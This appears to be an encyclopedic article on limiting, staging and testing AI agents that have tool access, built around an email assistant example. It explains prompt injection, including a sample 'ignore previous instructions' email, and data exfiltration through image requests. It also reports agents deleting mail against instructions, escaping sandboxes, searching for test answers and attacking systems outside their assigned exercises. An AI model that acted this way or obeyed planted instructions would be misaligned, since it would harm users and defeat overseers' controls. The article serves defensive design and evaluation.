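# Staged and Restricted Deployment of AI Agents with Access to Tools and Data

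## AI agents that can act, and what staged release means

An AI agent is an AI model, today usually a large language model (LLM), that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, with limited human direction. A tool is any function that lets the model read or change something outside itself, such as an inbox, a file store, a browser or a payment service. Developers and the organisations that adopt agents often release them to a few people first, or with some powers switched off, because an agent with access to someone's accounts can do damage that a chat program cannot.

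### How an agent works

A chat model takes in text and returns text, and the person reading decides what to do with it. In an agent, a surrounding program called the harness gives the model a list of tools and a format for requesting them. When the model's output contains a request, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the agent stops to ask a person. The software developer Simon Willison once gathered 211 definitions of "agent" from Twitter users. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on the definition that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes an agent, which directs its own process, from ordinary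 automation, which follows a fixed script.

Suppose an email assistant can read its user's inbox and a file store and can send messages. The user asks it to answer a supplier who wants a copy of last year's contract. The model requests a search of the inbox, and the harness returns the supplier's message. The model then requests a file search, gets two contracts with similar names, opens both, picks one, writes a reply, attaches the file and calls the send function. The assistant has sent a document outside the company in response to a one-sentence request, using a sequence of steps that nobody wrote in advance.

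Without a send function, the same model may still pick the wrong contract, but the result is a draft that the user can correct. Anthropic describes an agent as having four components: the model, the harness, the tools, and the environment, meaning the files and systems the agent can reach. It notes that most policy discussion concerns the model, although the stakes differ when the same agent runs on a corporate laptop rather than a personal phone. Six national cyber security agencies go further in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), writing that an agent's privileges "directly determine" the level of risk it can introduce. One of their examples of excessive permission is an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

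That is a little too strong, since the model matters too. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic says better training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing as models become more capable and gain more access. If a product's chance of failure falls tenfold but the developer connects the agent to systems where a failure does a hundred times as much damage, the expected harm rises tenfold.

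Email is a difficult first use for AI agents. *Agentic Email* (2026), a software engineer's warning about assistants that read, draft and reply on their own, attributes the danger to a combination that Willison named the "lethal trifecta": untrusted content, sensitive information and a channel to the outside. An inbox with an agent attached has all three. Strangers can write to it, it holds private business, and it receives password-reset messages for the user's other accounts. *Agentic Email* also describes a safer arrangement, in which the agent can only read mail, has no internet connection and leaves its drafts in a plain text file for a person to check. This removes the outside channel, but also much of the convenience. Several permission levels lie between this arrangement and full autonomy, and they differ in how far the agent may go before a person has to approve.

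### Four sources of harm

The email assistant can cause harm through honest error, through prompt injection, through misuse by its user, and through unauthorised action of its own.

A sensible precaution can fail because of an honest error, as a case from February 2026 shows. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent's software had to condense its running record to fit what the model can read at once, and by Yue's account this removed her instruction. The agent began deleting emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that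 hosted it.

Reports of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central reported that it deleted hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. All three accounts, and the explanation of what went wrong, rely on Yue's own posts. One case does not show how often this happens, but the mechanism is instructive. Only a sentence in its instructions held the agent back, and the test inbox was too small to reveal that the sentence could disappear.

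Small errors can also add up over long tasks. Shyamal Anadkat, a former engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If the steps fail independently and the agent never repairs a mistake, the chance of completing all 20 correctly is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. This estimate is pessimistic because real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, but they cannot take back an email once they have sent it.

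Prompt injection is text planted in an email, file or web page that an agent mistakes for an instruction. In Anthropic's illustration, a message in the inbox contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and forward the last ten emails to an outside address. The attacker needs only the user's email address. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this works. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this by separating commands from data, so that the database can never treat data as a command. An LLM has no such separation. It receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stretch of text, from which it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word.

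Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to give priority to genuine instructions or by marking outside text as data. David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever remove the flaw, so he advises against giving privileged tools to an LLM that processes email from strangers. An assistant designed to read all incoming mail, open private files and send replies on its own goes against that advice, and anyone who releases one accepts some remaining risk.

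Users may misuse an agent maliciously or carelessly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an agent that installs security updates and has broad write access to company machines. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both, deleting the logs. The weakness is that the agent has permissions the employee lacks. Similarly, a junior employee could ask an email assistant with access to a whole company's file store to summarise everyone's salary letters.

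An agent acts without authorisation when it takes a harmful step nobody requested, typically by going around a restriction. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to finish a task, and search a code project's history for the answers to a test. An email assistant without access to a folder might find a colleague's password in an old message and use it to open the folder.

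Unauthorised action is not always easy to distinguish from honest error. Yue's agent also did what she had forbidden, though apparently because the prohibition had dropped out of its record. Anthropic classes both as "model misbehavior", while Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* distinguishes deliberate misuse, unintentional failure, and the release of sensitive or harmful information. Separating error from unauthorised action is useful in practice because a stronger model may reduce the first and aggravate the second. Anthropic observes that less capable models misread situations more often, while more capable ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. Unauthorised action may also be harder to test for, because agents can change their behaviour during an evaluation, as the six agencies point out.

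### Staged and restricted deployment

Staged deployment releases an agent in steps. Each step adds users, permissions or both, and a condition must be met before the next one begins. For example, a company might give the email assistant to twenty employees with sending switched off, then switch it on once reviewers are satisfied with the drafts. Restricted deployment limits the agent to chosen users or holds back some capabilities, with or without a plan to widen access. A company that gives the assistant only to the legal department and keeps it there is using restricted deployment.

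An agent should advance to the next stage only when the condition is met. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release more loosely, as gradual release over a predetermined time, with monitoring and research in the intervals. A timetable alone would let an agent advance regardless of what the monitoring found. The limits on access must also hold throughout each stage. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the weights leaked 12 days later.

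The best-known early case of staged release is OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs but could not take actions. It came in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI published the version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to fabricate news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse, and it wanted time to study each size before releasing the next. During the staged release, it also gave four research institutions restricted access to the unreleased model, by agreement, so that they could study it.

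Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and OpenAI took the small last increase as a reason to release the largest. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, though OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

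The company also reported no strong evidence of misuse. That finding deserves limited weight because it came largely from watching public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that state-backed groups would be hard to observe. Withholding the model was becoming less effective anyway, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

Much about staged release changes when the system can act. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by publishing progressively larger versions, whereas the developer of an agent can keep the same model and give it more users, more tools or fewer required approvals. Most of the harms people feared from GPT-2 required someone to intend them and get the text to victims, but an email assistant can send a confidential contract to the wrong supplier without anyone intending harm. OpenAI could not recall GPT-2's weights once people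 had downloaded them. A company can switch off an agent that it hosts, but it cannot recall messages the agent has already sent.

### Precaution and the parts of a release rule

The case for restricting an agent before anything has gone wrong draws on environmental policy. Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Applied to agents, the principle would cover an assistant that might send a client's records to a stranger, but not one that files a newsletter in the wrong folder. The six cyber agencies reason similarly about agents. Biometric Update reported their advice that organisations should assume these systems may behave unexpectedly and should prioritise resilience and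 reversibility. People disagree about how much suspicion should be enough to justify a restriction.

Turning this attitude into a rule requires five parts: a trigger that brings the rule into play, a standard of evidence, a restriction, a condition for loosening the restriction, and a person or body with authority to decide. The standard of evidence sets how sure the decision-maker must be that the trigger has or has not occurred. The table compares OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 with an invented rule for the email assistant.

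| Part | GPT-2 in 2019 | Email assistant (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fear that larger versions would aid disinformation and abuse | A proposal to let the assistant send mail outside the company |
| Standard of evidence | OpenAI's judgement of the research and of signs of misuse | The risk counts as real unless tests on full-sized inboxes, with planted attacks, show otherwise |
| Restriction | Larger versions withheld from the public | Drafts only, and a person presses send |
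| Condition for loosening | Time to study each size, and no alarming findings | An agreed number of reviewed drafts with no wrong recipient and no obeyed injection |
| Authority | OpenAI | A security officer with no stake in the launch date |

A rule can look complete and still lack one of these. Anthropic built its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. The policy therefore had a trigger and a restriction. When it revised the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models clearly approached a threshold, but the available tests could not establish whether they had passed it. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments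 to do the same.

GPT-2's release was most open to criticism for concentrating authority in OpenAI, which wrote the rule, weighed the evidence and chose who would see the model early. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who receives early access. Outside auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access to the model over an unflattering result.

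## Limiting what an agent may read, change and send

A permission level sets what an agent may do with a tool. At the lowest level, the agent can only read. At the second, it can write drafts. At the third, it can act after a person approves, and at the highest, it can act without approval. An agent can have a different level for each tool, so the email assistant might be able to change its user's calendar without approval but only read the company's file store.

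### Four permission levels for an email assistant

With read-only access, the assistant can search the inbox and file store and answer questions about them. It cannot send the wrong contract or delete a message, which removes the most harmful results of honest mistakes. It can still misreport a deadline, and a planted instruction can still distort a summary. Read-only access also does not stop a junior employee from using the assistant to read everyone's salary letters.

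Some tools that seem only to read can also send. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any tool that makes a web request can carry stolen data, even if it only loads an image. Suppose a planted instruction makes the assistant add an image from the attacker's server to its summary, with the text of a private email in the image's web address. When the image loads on the user's screen, the server receives the address and the email text in it. An assistant that can fetch outside pages or images can therefore send data out, even if its settings describe its access as read-only.

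Draft-only access limits the assistant to writing drafts, which have no effect until a person acts on them. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call this write staging, in which a draft layer turns an action that would be hard to undo into one that a person can discard. The user opens the draft and sends it from their own account, so the agent has no permission to send that an attacker could exploit. A planted instruction can still make the agent put a stranger's bank details into a reply to a real supplier, and whether that reply goes out depends on how carefully the user reads it.

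When the assistant may act only after approval, it prepares the message and software holds it until someone approves it. To the user this looks much like draft-only access, but the agent's side of the system has permission to send, so a fault in the approval software or a second route to the mail server could let a message out without approval. Approval also does little against misuse if the person who makes the request also approves it. For example, an employee who wants to send a client's records to a private address will approve the message.

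An assistant that acts alone can cause all four kinds of harm: honest error, prompt injection, misuse and unauthorised action. Its owner can still restrict what the send tool accepts, for instance by allowing only certain addresses or limiting the number of messages an hour. Safin and Balta call this tool fencing. The tool's code checks each request and rejects any that breaks the limits, whatever the model produced. An assistant that can write only to colleagues, but without asking, may well be safer than one that can write to anybody once a hurried user approves.

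Safin and Balta treat approval and reversibility separately, because an approved payment is as hard to undo as an unapproved one. They are less convincing when they classify email as reversible in one example, where an agent sorts documents for a public body and emails them to the responsible office. They reason that staff who receive a misdirected document can correct the error. That is true among colleagues, but if a confidential contract reaches a rival supplier, correcting the error does not undo the disclosure.

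### Two published schemes

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes permission tiers for agents that manage Kubernetes, software for running applications across many machines. An agent's freedom depends on what a tool does and which environment it acts in: development, where programmers try out changes; staging, where they test them before release; or production, which serves real customers.

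| Tool tier | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (request a change) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, and a person reviews the request |
| Act (make a change) | Automatic | Notify a person | After approval |
| Destructive (delete) | After approval | After approval | Denied |

For an email assistant, searching would count as observing, drafting as proposing, sending as acting and permanent deletion as destructive. A mailbox of invented messages would count as a development environment. In the live inbox, the assistant would need approval to send messages and could never permanently delete any, even with its user's approval.

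*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) grades the whole agent instead. A Level 0 agent works only in a sandbox, without sensitive data. A Level 1 agent retrieves and summarises approved information, a Level 2 agent prepares actions for a person to approve, and a Level 3 agent carries out limited actions within set bounds. A Level 4 agent runs entire approved workflows under continuous monitoring, with records detailed enough to replay its decisions. Sure recommends that most companies begin with Levels 1 and 2.

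The Kubernetes tiers describe mixed permissions better than CAGE-1 does because they give each tool its own rule. An assistant that manages a calendar on its own but can only read client files has no obvious CAGE-1 level. The tiers also permanently bar agents from deleting in production, however well they have performed. CAGE-1's levels include no such limit, although Sure writes that some actions should never be given to an agent.

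CAGE-1 is more useful than the Kubernetes tiers for deciding whether an agent is ready to move up, because the tiers set out what an agent may do in each environment but not how much evidence it needs to get there. CAGE-1 scores each control from 0 (uncontrolled) to 4 (assured), and says a high-risk agent should score at least 3 on its high-risk controls before going into production. A control scores 1 if it depends on manual review, 2 if it is documented and 3 if software enforces it. A written policy that the assistant must not email clients would score 2, and a mail server that blocks such messages would score 3.

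Both schemes are still designs without test results. Podala Narasimha describes how the proposed defences would handle four attacks but reports no measured success rates, and the worked cases in CAGE-1 are illustrations.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Rules set for each tool separately can miss risks that arise when an agent uses several tools together. Microsoft's (2026) guidance on giving agents only the access they need describes an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk, but together they let the agent combine information and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole.

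The lethal trifecta is a combination of three conditions that lets an attacker steal data. In Willison's example, an attacker emails the assistant instructions to forward its user's password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete them. This works only if the model receives the attacker's text, can read the reset messages, and can send them out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft.

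Filtering out malicious messages is a weaker defence. Vendors often advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. If an attacker sends 20 differently worded messages, and each has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

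- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

A session here is one run that starts with an empty context. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta's C is broader than Willison's outside channel because "change state" also covers deleting a file or altering a record. The rule is more permissive than Willison's advice to avoid the combination entirely.

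Meta illustrates the choice with an email bot. The bot could avoid untrusted input (A) by processing mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, but it could then not answer a new supplier, and a friend might still forward a stranger's text. It could avoid private data (B) by running in, perhaps, a test environment, but that defeats the purpose of an assistant for a real inbox. It could restrict outgoing mail (C) by sending new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

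The third option is the least disruptive for most users, so the assistant should lose the ability to send messages to strangers on its own. The restriction must also cover indirect ways of sending mail, such as forwarding rules. If the assistant can create one, a single planted instruction could redirect all of its user's future mail without the assistant sending anything.

Another solution is to divide the work between two agents. Podala Narasimha describes a reader agent that handles untrusted text but can't communicate externally, and a planner agent that never sees the raw text. The reader might turn a supplier's email into a name, a request and a deadline, which the planner treats as quoted data. An attacker can still falsify the deadline, but will find it much harder to make the planner do something new. Meta also allows a single agent's permissions to change during a session. For example,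 the agent might research on the web first, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. This change has to be one-way, because text from the web is still in the agent's context.

The Rule of Two targets the worst results of prompt injection, and Meta warns that it does not protect against agent mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that satisfies the rule because it reads only trusted data, but it can change live company systems, so an error could still take a service offline. An assistant that handles only internal mail would also satisfy the rule and could still delete every message in the inbox.

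### An instruction is not a permission limit

Summer Yue lost email to her OpenClaw agent in February 2026, with no attacker involved. As described earlier, the software dropped her instruction to wait for approval when it condensed the agent's record. Windows Central reported that she had beforehand removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files.

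The agent had permission to delete throughout. Yue finally stopped it by ending all of its processes on the host computer. The agent later acknowledged the violation and said it had saved a hard rule to its memory to show the plan, get explicit approval, and then execute. The software may reload a saved rule more reliably than a line in a long conversation. But the rule is still text that the model has to interpret, and saving it did not remove any of the agent's permissions.

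A permission limit works outside the model. If Yue had connected the agent with a credential that did not allow deletion, the mail service would have rejected every attempt to delete her email with an error message, whether or not her instruction was still in the context. Podala Narasimha writes that "the model is not a security boundary", meaning that each control should still hold if an attacker has taken over the agent completely. Instructions are still worth writing because they make bad actions less frequent, but they cannot limit how much damage the agent can do.

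In the same month, Microsoft (2026) advised running OpenClaw only in isolated environments, with credentials created for it and no access to sensitive data. That excludes a person's main inbox, so following the advice would have prevented Yue's loss, but only by ruling out the task she wanted done. Tools for granting narrower access matter for this reason.

### Identity, credentials and sandboxes

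An agent that logs in as its user can do everything the user can, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them acted. Microsoft therefore recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a stated purpose. When several agents share one password, it is hard to tell them apart or to revoke one agent's access without disrupting the others.

Giving an agent a separate identity can create a new problem if the agent has more access than the person using it. The employee who asked for everyone's salary letters was exploiting such a gap. Podala Narasimha proposes a token, a digital pass, that names both the user and the agent, so that the file store allows only what both may do. If the agent can open the legal and sales folders but the employee can open only sales, the agent can open only sales when acting for that employee.

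Even this permits too much for many tasks, so an agent's permissions should depend on the task as well as on the person it acts for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) observes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take. For example, a finance director may have permission to open the payroll file and to send email, but that does not mean the director has asked the assistant to email the file.

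Microsoft suggests giving the agent a stable identity but temporary rights. Normally the assistant would hold a minimal role, such as one that only lets it search approved folders. For the supplier's request, it would receive the right to attach one file and write to one address, and would lose that right when the task ended. The mail server and file store should each check the permission on every request, because otherwise a single component that fails to check it can let any request through.

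Teams rarely plan to give an agent too much access. In Microsoft's account, a team gives an agent a broad reading role because that is quick to do, then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds. Someone grants wider write access than necessary, and nobody narrows it later. Temporary access also becomes permanent if it has no expiry mechanism.

Keeping passwords away from the model also helps. In Podala Narasimha's design, the tool server holds the credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf, so the agent never sees them and cannot reveal them. Email makes this harder, because people send each other passwords and websites send reset links. A mail tool would have to hide those messages before passing the inbox to the model.

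A sandbox limits the files, programs and network addresses that an agent can reach directly. It matters most when the agent writes and runs code. Podala Narasimha recommends a fresh sandbox for each session, with no credentials and normally no access to outside networks. Ordinary software containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine they run on, so one flaw in the kernel may let code escape. Stronger sandboxes put a second kernel between the code and the machine's own kernel. No sandbox controls what an agent does through the tools it is allowed to use, so even a fully isolated assistant can send the wrong contract if it has a working send tool.

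According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the Windows agent workspace gives each agent its own account and its own contained Windows session, so that people can distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. The feature was in preview and off by default, and only an administrator could switch it on.

In the December 2025 version, an agent could request access to six personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. For each agent, the user could choose to always allow access, never allow it or be asked every time. Windows enforced this choice, but the setting covered all six folders together and granted both reading and writing. An agent that needed to read one contract could therefore also get permission to change family photographs.

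### Tightening access during a task

Permissions that were reasonable at the start of a task can become too broad if the agent encounters untrusted material or strays beyond its assignment, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) explains. On October 19, Abdo (2026) announced Microsoft's response, a set of controls that adjust an agent's access while it works, in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*.

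Microsoft's new controls give each agent a continuously updated risk score. Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, reports that the score rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. As it rises, the agent may first lose the ability to change anything but still be able to read. The system can also hold consequential actions until a person approves them, and at the highest scores it isolates or stops the agent.

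If the email assistant opens a suspicious attachment and then starts searching for passwords, the company could remove its power to send and delete but let it finish summarising the inbox. This is less disruptive than shutting the assistant down, so a security team may be more willing to do it on weak evidence. It works only if the block covers every way the assistant can send data out, including web requests. Otherwise the assistant would still have private data, the attacker's text and a way to send data to the attacker.

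The score also has to rise before the harm occurs, and a message with the wrong attachment may look completely ordinary until someone opens it. Microsoft's controls also include fixed limits, which do not depend on noticing anything. An agent receives access for one task, only until that task ends, and can never hold authority that the employee it works for lacks. One of the available sandboxes runs its monitoring outside the sandbox, so a compromised agent cannot turn it off. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had argued for this approach in an essay that Riley quotes, writing that the most trustworthy system will be "the one that enables us to trust the model the least."

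A company can apply these limits only to agents it knows about. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft's tools can now discover 60 types of agent on employees' machines, but that they depend on observed activity, not installation alone. An employee could therefore install an agent and connect it to a mailbox before the company learns it exists.

### Approving one exact action

A vague approval prompt such as "May I go ahead?" lets the agent decide afterwards what was approved. In Podala Narasimha's design, a gateway between the agent and its tools suspends a proposed action and shows the approver who requested it, why, and exactly what it would change. The approval expires after a set time and applies to a hash, a short fingerprint that the gateway computes from the tool and its inputs.

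If the user approves sending last year's contract to the supplier and a planted instruction then changes the address, the fingerprint no longer matches and the gateway must request approval again. For email, the fingerprint should also cover the attachment's contents, because someone can replace them without changing the file's name.

The approver also needs the right authority. In Sure's example, an employee asks a finance agent to pay a vendor $75,000. The employee may create payment requests, but company policy requires a finance approver for anything above $50,000. The agent may prepare the payment, but the system holds it until the finance approver agrees. Similarly, if an email assistant is sending client records, one employee could request the message and another could release it.

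Approval is a safeguard only if people read what they approve. Podala Narasimha lists approval fatigue, the loss of attention after too many prompts, among the remaining drawbacks of the Kubernetes design. Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. Neither reports measurements of how often this happens, so neither can show how much protection approval adds in practice.

When nearly all of an assistant's requests are correct, attentive and inattentive users will both approve nearly all of them, so approval rates alone would not distinguish the two groups. If an assistant makes 100 requests each working day and one in 500 is wrong, the user will see one bad request a week on average. To find out whether the user would catch it, a company could insert some plainly wrong requests, block them from taking effect, and count how many the user approves.

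People can also stop using approval altogether. In Windows, choosing "allow always" once does this for file access, and developers sometimes change the default themselves. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, notes that Anthropic has made auto mode the default for its coding agent, Claude Code, on three subscription plans. In auto mode, the agent takes many actions without asking its user. Willison sees the change as a sign of Anthropic's confidence in auto mode.

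Designers can have good reasons to drop approval. The public body in Safin and Balta's example could have required an expert to confirm every document before the agent emailed it. As the sorting became more accurate, the designers left that check out of the live system and sent a document to an expert only when the system's confidence fell below a threshold. This is a sensible way to handle documents that are hard to classify, but it would protect less against prompt injection, because a planted instruction may not lower the system's confidence.

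A company can keep approval useful by asking for it less often. It could block the email assistant from permanently deleting anything, let it send routine messages to colleagues without approval, and require approval only for new outside recipients and for attachments from client files. The user might then see three requests a day instead of a hundred, and would have a reason to read each one.

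## Testing an agent before its access is widened

Before a company lets its email assistant write to strangers without approval, it needs a rough idea of how often the assistant would send something it should not. Developers mostly test for two kinds of failure. They measure resistance to prompt injection by planting hostile instructions in the material an agent reads and counting how often it follows them. They measure unauthorised action, which requires no attacker, by giving the agent a task and a restriction that gets in its way, then counting how often it goes around the restriction.

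### Resistance to prompt injection

In August 2025 Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an agent that works inside the user's web browser. Willison (2025) reports that Anthropic had run 123 adversarial test cases against it in autonomous mode, in which it acts without asking the user. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added safeguards and 11.2% of the time afterwards. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the safeguards included control over which sites the agent could visit and a prompt to the user before it published anything, made a purchase or shared personal data. Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when releasing such an agent would be a good idea.

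*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants sent 1.8 million attacks against 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 of the attacks, only about one in 30, made an agent break its rules. When the organisers tried a selection of the best attacks on 19 models, though, nearly all of the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

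The rates have fallen a long way since then. No attack now succeeds against Anthropic's newer models on the test it built for the 2025 pilot, and Anthropic has retired that test. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports results from a harder replacement, which uses attacks from professional red-teamers, people paid to find a system's weaknesses before criminals do. OpenAI had Gray Swan test its GPT-6 Astra model on 1,810 selected attacks and reported the results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Gray Swan's figures for Anthropic's models come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

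| Injection test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's browser agent, no added safeguards | Opus 4.5: 17.6% | Opus 5: 3.8% |
| Anthropic's browser agent, with safeguards | Opus 4.5: 16.7% | Opus 5: 0% |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |

Opus 5.5, which followed in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The two Gray Swan rows may come from different versions of the benchmark, so they are a poor basis for ranking the two companies.

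The safeguards in the second row are programs outside the main model. Probes scan each page or email for likely attacks and warn the model, and a classifier compares each action with the user's request and blocks any action that does not match. With both on, no attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

### Why the same agent gets different rates

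An attack success rate depends on the attacks as much as on the agent. In late 2025 Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for its browser agent against an automated attacker that combined known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described that 1% as a meaningful risk. On a newer test with stronger attacks, attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards of November 2025. Anthropic also changed other details of its testing, but the stronger attacks probably explain much of the difference. A company that had widened access based on the 1% rate would have underestimated what a skilled attacker could do.

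The attack success rate also depends on where the agent works. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted every attack across 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. According to VentureBeat's account of the later Opus 4.8's system card, single attempts against that model in coding succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards. These rates alone don't show whether the newer model was more vulnerable in coding or faced better attacks.

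A developer's own test may overstate how well its model resists attacks. In OpenAI's internal test, 0.21% of attacks on Astra succeeded, down from 3.77%, which is about an eighteenfold drop. In Gray Swan's outside test, the success rate fell about threefold. The internal test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, and a model should do best against the kind of attack it was trained on. Gray Swan's result is therefore the better guide for the email assistant.

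The denominator of an attack success rate also needs checking. Anthropic counts only attacks that reached the model, since an agent sometimes completes its task without opening the page that holds the planted text. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it means that 3.8% is the success rate among attacks that reached the model, not among all planted attacks.

### Unauthorised action

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI then built a test to see whether other models would do something similar. It used the hardest exercises, in which the agent must break into an assigned target and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI added a honeypot to these exercises by planting a second string in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the agent had no permission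 to attack. Breaking into the honeypot took real effort but was easier than solving the assigned problem.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to access the honeypots in 56% of runs (55.4% in the system card published two days later), and Astra in none. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs, and in the rest it failed without trying the easier target. Neither model had its production safeguards against hacking, and OpenAI chose the tasks to be as frustrating as possible, so the 56% is not an estimate of how often Sol misbehaves for ordinary customers.

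AISI got a less reassuring result from a different test of the same model, which had never touched OpenAI's two planted services. Its testers put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went outside the exercise and attacked targets on the simulated internet. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, that fell to 2 of 500. Astra often asked for permission before such actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

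OpenAI's workplace tests are closer to the email assistant's job. They gave the models tasks in messaging, email, browsing and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the agent must stop and ask its user.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
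|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped Sol a great deal and Astra only a little. The third row matters most for a company about to connect Astra to its files and outgoing mail. On these deliberately difficult tasks, Astra still leaked data more than 4% of the time, and telling it when to ask made no visible difference to that rate. This is a reason to keep a person or a mail-server rule between the assistant and the outside world, even with the better model.

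### Replaying real work

Tests full of traps are good at exposing weaknesses, but they give little idea of how often an agent fails in normal use. To estimate that, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had Sol and Astra each produce a new one. Another model simulated the tools, so no real systems or data were changed. An automated monitor graded the behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off monitoring.

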